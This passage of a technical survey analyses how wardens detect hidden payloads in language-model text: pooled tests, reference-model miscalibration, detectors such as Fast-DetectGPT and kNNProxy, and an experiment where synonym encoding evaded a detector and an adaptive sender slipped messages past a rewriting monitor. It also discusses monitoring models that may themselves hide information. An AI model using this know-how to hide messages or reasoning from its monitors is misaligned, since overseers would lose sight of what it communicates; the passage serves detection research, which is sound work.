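The theorem also assumes that the locations of the payload look random to the warden. Ker showed that this requires a secret key at least proportional in length to the payload. The theorem treats the cover as independent bits, which real text is not, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the result to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) applied it to the size of a single cover and reported experiments with three real embedding methods.

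### When the payload can grow faster

The law applies only if embedding leaves some evidence. If it leaves none, the safe payload grows in direct proportion to the amount of text. The matched code in the pond example leaves none, so 10,000 positions can carry 17,500 bits and a million can carry 1.75 million.

Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought that such perfect systems would probably never exist for complex covers such as digital media, because neither side knows the cover source perfectly. This obstacle disappears when the expected cover text is a language model's own output, because a sender who runs the model can read the exact probabilities. Distribution-preserving schemes can then avoid the square-root limit, at least against wardens with realistic computing power. Fleshman calculates that even after a million messages, rounding in STEALTH's sampler would give a warden an advantage of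 less than 0.2 percentage points. Programs that leak more per token are still vulnerable. For example, Meteor's rounding errors would give a warden who modelled them about 420 bits of evidence over 100 texts of 100 tokens each.

The square-root law also assumes that the warden knows exactly what cover objects look like. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, studied a sender who hides a signal in a noisy channel. If the warden knows the exact noise level, the safe payload grows with the square root of the number of transmissions. If the warden knows only a range for the noise level, the payload can grow in direct proportion to the number of transmissions, because the extra noise could come from the channel itself. The equivalent for text is an unknown bias in the reference model, which averaging over more texts does not remove. Che and colleagues advise caution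 about results supporting the square-root law, since other models of steganography allow linear growth. They attribute the disagreement to different ideas of what counts as a realistic system.

With imperfect methods, the safe payload can also grow faster than the square root of the number of images over the range that researchers have tested. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich found in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2021) that senders were substantially harder to detect when they used their own detector to decide how much to hide in each image. Dworetzky and Fridrich tested such senders on sets of 16 to 4,096 images. When the sender and the warden had the same detector, the safe payload grew roughly as the number of images raised to a power of 0.8 to 0.85. At 0.85, a hundred times as many images can carry about 50 times the payload, compared with ten times under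 the square-root law.

They attribute this to images whose scores barely change when they carry a payload. A larger set contains more of these images, and the sender can fill them first. Text may have similar places to hide a payload, since Dai and Cai found many positions where a Huffman code almost exactly matched GPT-2's probabilities. But the image results don't show how often a sender could find enough of these positions.

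The advantage shrank when the warden used a different detector from the sender's. If the sender relied on the weakest of the four detectors and the warden used one of the other three, the exponent fell to 0.50–0.66 with cautious spreading of the payload and 0.13–0.40 with aggressive spreading. With aggressive spreading, even a detector worse than the sender's lowered the exponent slightly. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise wardens to keep their detectors secret.

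### Telling 64-bit from 16-bit text

Researchers have published very little work that pools test results across many language-model texts from one source. The usual classifiers score single sentences or posts, and researchers rarely test them on thousands of texts from the same source. An AUC of 0.51 could have gone unnoticed in Fleshman's comparisons, but a pooled test could confirm a real effect of that size with about 10,000 texts. STEALTH has a security proof, which gives independent reason to think there is no such effect, but many embedding methods have no proof.

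One of Fleshman's experiments combines evidence across texts to detect the precision of the sender's arithmetic. Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format. Rounding then depends on the hardware and the order of the calculations, so a receiver may compute slightly different probabilities from the sender's. In arithmetic coding, one such difference can corrupt the rest of the message. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic at both ends makes the differences small enough to avoid this problem on the hardware Fleshman tested.

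But few people generate text this way, because it took 2.5 to 5.5 times as long per token as STEALTH. A warden can run both a 16-bit and a 64-bit copy of the model and compute, over all the tokens in the sender's comments,

$$L=\sum_t \log_2\frac{P_{64}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P_{16}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

where x_t is a token and x_{<t} is everything before it, including the prompt. This is the likelihood-ratio test for two known models. Each token contributes very little, but the total tends to rise if the sender uses 64-bit arithmetic. With enough comments, Fleshman could reject the hypothesis of a 16-bit sender at the 5% significance level.

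The test detects how the sender runs the model, not whether the text contains a payload. An innocent person who used 64-bit arithmetic would produce the same result, so it is suspicious only if such people are rare.

The test also depends on whether the warden's 16-bit copy makes the same rounding errors as the ordinary source. Fleshman found that generating a text token by token and scoring it in a single pass gave different probabilities even on the same graphics processor, with an average total variation distance of 0.9% to 1.4% per token. If the errors in two 16-bit runs were unrelated, the 64-bit copy would fit both kinds of text better than the warden's 16-bit copy by about the same margin, so L would not distinguish them. The errors must have been related in Fleshman's experiment, but a warden with different hardware might need more comments or fail.

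### Texts that share prompts and topics

The sample-size formula assumes independent texts, but texts from one source often share a prompt, a topic or a style. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the scores of 1,300 texts have a pairwise correlation ρ of only 0.01, the variance of their average is 14 times what it would be if the texts were independent. The collection is equivalent to about 93 independent texts, and a threshold set to give 1% false positives under independence gives 27%. Collecting more texts barely helps, because the collection can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 100, independent texts.

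Correlation within groups raises the false positive rate less. Suppose the 1,300 texts are ten answers to each of 130 unrelated prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large as for independent texts, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 8%. The warden can reduce the problem by collecting answers to more prompts rather than more answers to the same prompts, which would add less information.

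Kashtan and Kipnis faced similar dependence between sentences in an article. They note that short-range dependence has little effect on the threshold for higher criticism, but that other kinds can make the test less sensitive. They recommend setting the threshold on complete documents where possible. To judge a source, the warden would likewise need complete collections from innocent sources, and estimating a 1% false positive rate directly would take at least several hundred collections.

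Differences in format can also add up across a collection. Kashtan and Kipnis found that longer sentences had lower average log-loss, while the first sentence of a paragraph tended to have higher log-loss. A user who writes short paragraphs could therefore have consistently high log-loss. Kashtan and Kipnis adjusted for sentence length but not for position, and left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the test didn't work on them.

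A warden who knows the prompts can remove much of the effect of topic by generating ordinary answers to each prompt and comparing the suspect text with them. Fleshman's main comparisons used the same news articles for stego and ordinary comments. When training classifiers, he also put all the comments on an article in either the training data or the test data, because a classifier might otherwise have done well by recognising the article.

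A warden who has the prompt and the generator's exact probabilities can correct for topic more directly, by subtracting the entropy of the next-token distribution from each token's surprise. For ordinary samples, the expected difference is zero whatever the topic and preceding text, so the differences are uncorrelated even within a text. The warden can therefore add them up over thousands of texts without mistaking a surprising topic for evidence of a payload. With the wrong prompt or a different model, the expected difference is no longer zero and can again vary with the topic.

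## Why a smaller model's likelihood misses some payloads

A warden who can't run the generator may have to score its text with a smaller open model. Where the generator is almost certain of the next word, the smaller model may give several words similar probabilities. A payload that swaps one of those words for another would be obvious to a detector with the generator's probabilities, but it may not change the smaller model's score.

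### What the average score measures

Call the generator's next-token distribution P, the distribution of stego tokens S and the reference model's distribution Q. A test based on average log-loss can detect only the difference between the average surprise of stego text and of cover text under Q:

$$\Delta=\sum_x S(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}-\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}=\sum_x \bigl(S(x)-P(x)\bigr)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}$$

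This difference is zero whenever the payload moves probability only between tokens that are equally likely under Q, no matter how much it moves. It is also zero when increases and decreases in surprise cancel out.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email moving a meeting to Thursday. For the day, the generator gives "Thursday" a probability of 97% and three other weekdays 1% each. The warden has the email but not the request, so the reference model gives each of the four days 25%. A sender who encodes two random bits in the day uses all four equally often.

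| | Cover text (P) | Stego text (S) | Surprise under generator (bits) | Surprise under reference model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 97% | 25% | 0.04 | 2 |
| Each other day | 1% | 25% | 6.64 | 2 |
| Average for cover text | | | 0.24 | 2 |
| Average for stego text | | | 4.99 | 2 |

The KL divergence of S from P is 2.99 bits. A detector with the generator's probabilities would get about 30 bits of evidence from ten such positions, or odds of a billion to one. The reference model's score would provide no evidence over any number of positions, because it is 2 bits whichever day appears.

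Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this kind of failure with the split of cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}\right]=H(S)+D(S\|Q)$$

Text can therefore have a high log-loss because it is varied or because it doesn't fit the model. In the email example, stego text has 2 bits of entropy and fits the reference model perfectly. Cover text has 0.24 bits of entropy but diverges from the reference model by 1.76 bits, so both have a log-loss of 2 bits.

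Stego text can even score as less surprising than cover text. If the reference model gave "Thursday" 10% and the other days 30% each, stego text would average 2.13 bits and cover text 3.27, so a detector that flagged surprising text would be more likely to flag cover text. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem set out to explain a similar reversal in image models. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs like those they were trained on. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, report that the AUC for recognising the house numbers as unfamiliar could fall below 0.1. House numbers are simpler pictures, and their low entropy can outweigh their poor fit to the model.

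### Where the reference model goes wrong

In the first version of the email example, if people move meetings to each of the four days equally often, the reference model's 25% is the best estimate anyone could make without seeing the request. A larger reference model would do no better on this word. To improve on the estimate, the warden needs the request, or whatever documents or search results the generator used to write the email.

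Now suppose the email has already mentioned Thursday, which makes Thursday the likely day. A weak model may make poor use of this and rank Thursday only slightly ahead, at 28% against 24% for each of the others. Under this model, stego text averages only 0.16 bits more than cover text, compared with 4.75 bits more under the generator.

That small gap would be enough if the text contained only such positions, because the random variation would shrink along with it. In a real email, the surprise of each surrounding word varies by several bits, which hides the gap. Suppose one token in ten is such a position, and surprise has a standard deviation of 3 bits across tokens. By the sample-size formula for pooled tests, a warden who wants a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate needs about 520 tokens with the generator's probabilities and about 460,000 with the weak model's.

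Errors on cover text also make the test miss payloads, because they force the warden to raise the threshold. Suppose a payload raises a text's score by 3 standard deviations. Without these errors, a threshold of 2.3 standard deviations gives a 1% false positive rate and catches 75% of stego texts. If 5% of cover texts are on subjects that the reference model handles badly, and these score 5 standard deviations too high, the warden has to raise the threshold to 5.8 to keep false positives at 1% overall. The test then catches only about 0.2% of stego texts on the other subjects, which the reference model handles well.

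*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) documents a similar problem in trained detectors of machine writing. At a 1% false positive rate, detectors trained on one benchmark did far worse on others, and several detected almost no machine-generated text. One detector with a high AUC labelled most human writing from unfamiliar domains as machine-generated when set to a usable threshold.

### Calibrated on average but wrong in context

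Good calibration scores don't rule out these failures. *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of calibration for token probabilities. It groups similar probabilities across all the tokens in a model's vocabulary and checks how often the tokens in each group actually appear.

The reference model in the first version of the email example would get a perfect result. It gives each of four days a probability of 25%, and exactly one of them appears in each email, so tokens with a probability of 25% appear a quarter of the time. This would be true even if the generator wrote "Thursday" in every email. Checking each day separately would be stricter, but the model would still pass if users requested the four days equally often. The errors show up only after grouping the emails by the day the user requested.

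A model that ignored context and always gave each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language would also be calibrated on average, but it could not detect a common word in the wrong place.

Liu and colleagues combined results across tokens because most tokens are too rare to check individually. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the vocabulary never appeared, and another 41% appeared at most ten times. Checking each context is even harder because most long contexts occur only once. A warden could measure the frequencies directly by generating many continuations of the same prompt, but would need access to the generator and the prompt.

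Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to predictions of whether a model's answer is reliable, with groups such as medical questions. A warden could similarly check a reference model by topic, language and text length. This check would catch a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport, but not an error that depends on something the warden hasn't recorded, such as the requested meeting day.

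### What a log-loss does limit

The reference model's score does limit how much a text can carry. KL divergence is never negative, so the earlier split of the log-loss implies

$$H(S)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}\right]$$

A payload can't exceed the entropy of the stego distribution, so the expected log-loss of stego text under any reference model is an upper limit on its payload. If a sender's texts have an average log-loss of 3 bits per token, a 200-token text can carry at most 600 bits on average, or 75 characters at 8 bits each.

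This limit holds even if the reference model is badly wrong. In the email example, the limit is 2 bits per position under the reference model, which is exactly what the sender hides. Under the generator it is 4.99 bits, which is correct but much looser. The most useful model here is the one closest to the stego distribution, which may not be the generator.

The limit applies to an average, but a similar one holds for single texts. A text with a total surprise of at most b bits has a probability of at least 2^(−b) under Q. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^b such texts. A sender with a random k-bit message needs a different text for each of the 2^k possible messages. So whatever code the sender uses, at most one message in 1,024 can produce a text with a total surprise of k − 10 bits or less.

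*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same principle to limit how much data an attacker could smuggle out of a server in a language model's responses. A filter blocks any response whose likelihood is too low for its length, without having to work out whether it contains hidden data. With a cutoff of 3 bits per token, for example, at most 2^(3n) different responses of n tokens could get through, so each could carry at most 3n bits.

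For the same reason, the limit can't show that a text contains a payload. A low log-loss can rule out a large payload, but a high one only means that a large payload is possible. Cover emails also score 2 bits under the reference model, and they contain no payload. With distribution-preserving embedding, even the generator gives the same average log-loss to text with no payload and text with the largest payload its entropy allows.

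### Why more text doesn't remove the bias

Pooling many texts reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a reference model that is wrong in the same direction each time. Suppose the model's errors raise a source's expected score by 0.05 standard deviations per text. A threshold that should have a 1% false positive rate for an average of n independent texts then has a rate of

$$1-\Phi\!\left(2.326-0.05\sqrt{n}\right)$$

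| Texts from an innocent source | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 3.4% |
| 1,300 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 89% |

The warden would never notice this error in single texts, but in a pooled test of 1,300 texts it would cause a false accusation nearly a third of the time. A pooled test needs about that many texts to detect a payload that shifts scores by 0.1 standard deviations. An error of the same size in the other direction would hide half of that shift and cut the detection rate from 90% to 30%.

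A warden could subtract the bias if they knew it, but estimating an average to within 0.01 standard deviations (one standard error) takes about 10,000 cover texts. An error of that size would raise the false positive rate of a test on 1,300 texts from 1% to about 2.5%. The cover texts must also resemble the source's own. If the reference model's errors depend on topic, an estimate from 10,000 news summaries won't correct its bias on poetry.

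### How well calibrated language models are

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that researchers call "calibration": whether a model's samples match a specified distribution, whether its confidence matches its correctness, whether its outputs cover the range of valid responses, and whether it judges its own competence accurately. A warden instead needs to know whether the reference model's token probabilities match the token frequencies in another model's ordinary output. Most published calibration measurements are only indirect evidence about this.

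The most favourable evidence concerns base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, say that these models are typically well calibrated for single tokens because miscalibration leaves an easy way to reduce the training loss. If a model assigned a 70% probability to outcomes that happened 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and training should usually find such a simple improvement. This argument covers only errors that are easy to correct in training, and only text like the training data, so it doesn't imply that a small base model will be calibrated on a large chatbot's output.

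By one measure, making models larger helps less than one might expect. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own writing with the models' log-loss on human writing. They tested four families of base models, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. Entropy was higher than log-loss, and the gap widened as the models wrote more.

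In the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 on prose (articles and stories) and −0.35 on code. At those rates, increasing model size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would roughly halve the gap on prose and cut it by about four-fifths on code. In the two older families, model size had almost no effect on the gap on prose. Cao and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks more slowly on prose because prose contains more rare words and ideas, which may appear only once in the training data.

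These gaps grow as small errors accumulate while a model continues its own text, so they don't directly measure how well it scores existing text. But they matter for setting thresholds, because long outputs from a base model become less predictable than human writing, and a threshold based on human writing is likely to flag too many of them.

Missed payloads are more likely when the generator's word probabilities are more concentrated than the reference model's. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, lowers its entropy and raises its log-loss on human text, and that the largest instruction-tuned models had less entropy than they should. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Glimpse* that larger models tend to put more probability on their top choice, with a steeper drop after it. When a small base model scores a large chatbot's text,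 it may therefore often give moderate probabilities to several words where the chatbot gives one a much higher probability, as in the email example.

Studies of models' confidence in their answers disagree about how much instruction tuning matters. They usually report expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and found that tuning increased this error by 13.1% on average, or by 15.8% with the standard chat format added. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, regardless of the tuning dataset.

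*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found a less consistent pattern when models had to identify what a user wanted. Tuning worsened calibration in five of eight models and improved it in the other three. It roughly halved the calibration error in two Qwen2.5 models.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling many answers to a question and counting how many meant the same thing. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

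Calibration also varies with language. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 stayed calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A warden has to measure a reference model's bias on the generator, language and kind of text in question, because the model's size or type can't predict it.

### Subtracting the expected surprise

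Subtracting the entropy of the generator's distribution from each token's surprise corrects for topic, but it doesn't ensure detection. Radvand and colleagues' guarantee for a test based on this difference holds only when text from any other source has a cross-entropy that differs from the entropy. The three-word code in the pond example breaks that condition because its cross-entropy and the entropy are both 1.75 bits.

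A warden without the generator has to use the entropy of Q instead. The correction then subtracts the same amount from cover and stego text in the same context, so it can't widen the gap between them. In the email example, it subtracts 2 bits from both, and the gap stays at zero. When the weak model gives "Thursday" 28%, the gap stays at 0.16 bits. The correction can still help a lot by removing differences in difficulty between topics and sentences, which would otherwise hide a small gap.

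Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, use this correction to tell machine writing from human writing. One model scores the text, and another, which may be the same model, supplies the alternatives that could have appeared at each position. If Q is the scoring model and R the sampling model, the score is

$$d=\frac{\sum_t\left(\log_2 Q(x_t)-\mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}},\qquad \mu_t=\sum_v R(v)\log_2 Q(v)$$

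where v runs over the vocabulary, all the probabilities depend on the text before position t, and σ_t² is the variance of log₂ Q(v) when v comes from R. If both models are the same, −μ_t is the entropy, and the numerator is the total log-probability plus the total entropy.

The correction made a large difference in their tests on text from five open models. With the true generator, the average AUC was 0.87 for log-likelihood alone, 0.50 for entropy alone, and 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.97 with two fixed models in place of the true generator. *FIBER* (2026) still uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as its main signal for detecting machine text.

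A detector can tell human and machine writing apart even if its reference model captures only some of the differences between them. But if a payload changes only word choices that the reference model scores alike, a detector that is excellent at identifying machine writing could miss the payload completely.

### Comparing two models

Taking the ratio of two models' likelihoods removes the entropy of the text from the expected score. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that for stego text and two reference models Q₁ and Q₂,

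$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\left[\log_2\frac{Q_1(x)}{Q_2(x)}\right]=D(S\|Q_2)-D(S\|Q_1)$$

The score therefore measures which model fits the text better, regardless of how varied the text is. If Q₁ is the generator and Q₂ is the reference model that gives each day 25%, cover text averages +1.76 bits per position and stego text averages −2.99.

Without the generator, the result depends on whether either model has learned the relevant preference. If one model gives "Thursday" 40% and the other three days 20% each, and the second gives all four 25%, the difference between their log-likelihoods averages +0.65 bits for cover text and −0.07 for stego text. The better model alone would show the same 0.72-bit gap, but comparing it with the weaker one cancels surprise that both share, such as from an unusual name elsewhere in the email. If both models give all four days 25%, the comparison can't distinguish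 cover text from stego text.

Binoculars also uses two models. *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its score as the ratio of the text's perplexity to a cross-perplexity, which is higher when one model gives low probability to tokens the other model predicts. Dividing by the cross-perplexity adjusts for text that is hard to predict in general, as the correction in Fast-DetectGPT does. In the email example, if both models give all four days equal probability, the log-loss and the cross-entropy are both 2 bits for cover and stego text alike, so Binoculars can't tell cover text from stego text either.

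Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT can both fail in specialised fields. In *DivScore*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested them on legal and medical writing, where human and machine text often had similar perplexity under a general model. On one collection of legal documents, the AUC for detecting GPT-4o's text was 0.38 for Binoculars and 0.46 for Fast-DetectGPT, both worse than guessing. Both reached 0.98 against DeepSeek-V3 on the same collection, so the failure depended on the generator as well as the subject.

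Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain such failures. It states that the AUC of a likelihood detector rises with

$$D(\text{human}\|\text{generator})-D(\text{reference}\|\text{generator})$$

This can't be true in general. Suppose each text is built from the names of four days. The generator writes "Thursday" 97% of the time, people write "Friday" 97% of the time, and both use each of the other three days 1% of the time. With a reference model that gives each day 25%, the formula gives 6.3 − 3.0 = 3.3 bits, which suggests easy detection. But every text of the same length has the same likelihood under that model, so the AUC is 0.5. A reference model can be fairly close to the generator overall and still fail to distinguish the texts that the detector needs to tell apart.

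### Recalibrating on the generator's ordinary output

A warden who can collect ordinary output from the generator can use it to correct the reference model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all of the model's distributions with a single setting. This can help if the distributions are all too flat, but four equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. In the version where "Thursday" has 28%, a low enough temperature would raise it to 97%, but would also make the model severely overconfident about most other words.

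Wong and colleagues' kNNProxy corrects the reference model's predictions separately in each context. It first runs the reference model over a collection of the generator's output and stores the model's internal vector for each context, along with the token that came next. To score a new text, it finds the k stored contexts most similar to the current one. The tokens that followed those contexts, weighted by similarity, form a second distribution, which it mixes with the reference model's own.

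Suppose the email has already mentioned Thursday and the reference model gives each day 25%. The stored contexts are similar enough to give "Thursday" 97% and the others 1% each. An equal mixture gives "Thursday" 61% and the others 13% each. Stego text then averages 2.39 bits and cover text 0.78, a gap of 1.6 bits, compared with zero under the reference model alone. If only the user's request named the day, the stored emails would contain a mixture of days after similar openings, and the correction would leave the probabilities near 25%.

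Wong and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.99 for detecting machine text across eight commercial models, compared with 0.89 for Fast-DetectGPT without the correction. The method needs samples of the generator's text but not its probabilities. They add that a single collection can become unreliable when the subject changes, because the nearest stored contexts are then poor matches. Their extended version keeps a separate collection for each domain and chooses the most suitable one.

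They also cite evidence that this kind of retrieval helps mainly with common tokens and does little for rare ones. This matters more in steganalysis than in detecting machine text, because a payload that makes rare words too frequent or too scarce may leave its evidence in the tokens that retrieval corrects least.

Another option is to get some of the generator's probabilities from the company that runs it. *Glimpse* takes the probability of each token in the text and of a few top choices, then estimates the rest by assuming that probabilities fall off in a regular pattern. Bao and colleagues used it with GPT-3.5 to score text from five commercial models and reached an average AUC of about 0.95. But the estimated part of the distribution includes the rare tokens. Companies can also withdraw access, and Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer provides the GPT-4 probabilities that *Glimpse*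 used by default.

Every form of recalibration also requires a sample free of payloads. If half of the sampled emails were stego text, a perfectly recalibrated model would give "Thursday" a probability of 61%, and the gap between stego and cover text would be 1.6 bits instead of 4.75. A warden can avoid this by generating the sample from a trusted copy of the model with ordinary sampling. Avoiding it is much harder when the model itself may be choosing to hide information. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting innocent reasoning from such a model is circular, because someone would first have to know which examples contain hidden information. They add that reasoning from a different model may not be a valid substitute, since normal reasoning varies considerably between models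 and training methods.

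## Small reference models tested on larger models' text, 2025–2026

Few studies have scored stego text with models smaller than the one that generated it. The most detailed is by Dimgba and Williams, whose STEGOGUARD-LM detector missed nearly every message hidden with synonyms. It did far better against a method in which the payload determined every token.

### The STEGOGUARD-LM experiment

The cover texts came from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each model answered 20 prompts four times. The prompts covered ten topics, half conversational and half technical, with target lengths of 64 and 256 tokens. Dimgba and Williams then tried three ways of hiding a message in each of the 160 answers.

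Rank encoding generates a new answer. At each position, the program ranks the most likely next tokens, and a secret key determines whether even or odd ranks stand for 0. The program then writes the highest-ranked token that stands for the next payload bit. This is always the first or second choice, except at the end, where the program searches further for a token that completes the sentence. Synonym encoding keeps the ordinary answer but replaces a few words using a shared list, such as "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. The third method inserts invisible Unicode characters, which a simple scanner found every time.

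All three methods worked on 104 of the 160 answers, and most of the others contained no usable synonym. The main comparison uses those 104 answers and the three stego versions of each. Because the cover and stego texts share generators, topics and lengths, the detector couldn't succeed just by recognising machine writing or a subject.

Two smaller chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored the texts. The detector combined 17 features:

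| Type of feature | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability scores | 5 from each model | Average log-probability, perplexity, variance of the log-probabilities, share of unusually improbable tokens, and variation between sentences |
| Differences between the models | 5 | Gaps between the two models' average log-probabilities, perplexities and shares of improbable tokens |
| Meaning | 2 | Whether Gemma judges that the answer addresses the prompt, and how similar the answer is to a paraphrase of itself |

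A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of these features into a score. To test the detector on a topic, Dimgba and Williams trained it and chose its thresholds on the other nine. They chose the strict threshold to target a 1% false positive rate and the sensitive one to get the best balance between missed messages and false alarms.

The AUC was 0.986 for rank encoding and 0.725 for synonyms. At the strict threshold, the detector flagged 51 of 104 rank-encoded messages, one of 104 synonym messages and one of 104 ordinary answers, a false positive rate of 0.96%.

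With the Unicode scanner included, the average AUC across all three methods was 0.904. This average hides the weak result for synonyms, which was 0.725, compared with 1.000 for Unicode and 0.986 for the other method. The probability scores provided most of the useful information. Without the scanner, they alone had a combined AUC of 0.891, and adding the other seven features raised it only to 0.897, so comparing the two small models added little.

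### Why rank encoding was easier to detect

One 67-token answer about debugging a data pipeline carried 67 bits with rank encoding, which used the payload to select every token, and 2 bits with synonym encoding, which changed only two words. Across the experiment, synonym messages carried one to four bits each, even in the longer answers.

Suppose a generator normally produces its first option 90% of the time and its second 10% of the time, while a random payload makes each equally likely. A detector with the exact probabilities gets an average of 0.74 bits of evidence from each such choice, or an overwhelming total of 49 bits over 67 positions. Two synonym pairs with the same 90–10 split give only 1.5 bits.

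Even an ideal detector would miss most messages that short. With two such pairs, the strongest evidence of a hidden message is that both words are the rarer option, which happens in 1% of cover texts and 25% of stego texts. Even a detector with the generator's own probabilities and the sender's word list could therefore catch only a quarter of the messages at a 1% false positive rate, and a better reference model would not raise that limit.

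A detector trained only to find synonym messages had an AUC of 0.738 on a slightly larger set of 108 answers. The shared detector did nearly as well, so handling several hiding methods at once explains little of its weakness.

The rank-encoded answers also contained visible mistakes. One answer about time management included "pro Crastination", "calenders" and "schedulING". Another had stray colons and an unfinished last sentence. A small model can assign these mistakes low probability without closely matching the generator's own probabilities. Dimgba and Williams acknowledge that such wording may have made detection easier, so a more careful method that changed just as many tokens might have been harder to detect.

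### Messages that the generator would have revealed

The small models still missed about half of the rank-encoded messages at the strict threshold. A warden with the generator, the prompt and the sampling settings should have caught nearly all of them, because the ordinary answers came from nucleus sampling set to keep only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. When the top token had more than 95% by itself, ordinary sampling could only produce that token, but rank encoding would still produce the second most likely one about half the time. A single second-choice token at such a point would reveal the message, apart from rare rounding differences, and an encoded answer of 60 tokens or more probably contained several.

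This follows from the two sampling methods, and the study didn't measure it. Dimgba and Williams didn't score the texts with their generators or measure how well the small models' probabilities matched the generators' ordinary output. The mismatch between models described in the previous section could explain the missed messages, but the study didn't isolate miscalibration as the cause. The detector also averaged its scores over whole texts, didn't use the sampling settings, and was trained on at most 160 ordinary answers.

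A few ordinary answers with unusually high scores may also have contributed by forcing the threshold up. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.986 would correspond to catching about 78% of rank messages at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.725 to catching about 7% of synonym messages. The actual figures were 49% and 1%, a shortfall that such outliers could cause.

At the sensitive threshold, the detector caught all the rank messages and 72 of the 104 synonym messages, but also flagged 35 ordinary answers. The swaps must have caused at least 37 of the synonym messages to be flagged, because the detector had not flagged the same answers without them. It may have flagged the rest even without the swaps. In one recorded example, nine of ten versions of the detector flagged an ordinary answer about time management, and all ten flagged it after the sender replaced "crucial"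 with "important".

### What a flag is worth

In a set of 100,000 texts where one in 1,000 carries a rank-encoded payload, the strict threshold would flag about 49 stego texts and 961 cover texts, so about 5% of the flagged texts would contain a payload.

| | Strict threshold | Sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers flagged | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Rank messages flagged | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
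| Synonym messages flagged | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| Correct flags if 1 text in 1,000 carries a rank message | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Correct flags if 1 text in 1,000 carries a synonym message | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At the strict threshold, a flagged text is no more likely to contain a synonym message than a text picked at random. The sensitive threshold flags most texts that contain synonym messages, but a flagged text's odds of containing one are still only twice those of a random text.

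The 5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm in 104 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.02% to 5.2%, so the share of correct flags could be from about 1% to 67%. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 6,100 ordinary texts with no false alarms.

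A method that is easier to detect can still leak more information. If a monitor blocked every text flagged at the strict threshold, a 67-token answer like the one about the data pipeline would still deliver an average of 34 bits with rank encoding, compared with 2 bits with synonyms. But a sender using rank encoding would be flagged about half the time, which might matter more to someone who needs to avoid suspicion.

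Dimgba and Williams also used 48 of the answers to test a sender who learned whether each message had got through and could switch methods. The monitor rewrote any text that the detector flagged at its sensitive threshold. After three rounds of feedback, a sender who switched methods delivered 19 bits per round across the 48 answers, and one who repeated the same attempt delivered 10. Every successful message used synonyms. The gain came from only six answers and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The detector had also seen most of the ordinary answers in training.

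### Hiding one text in another of the same length

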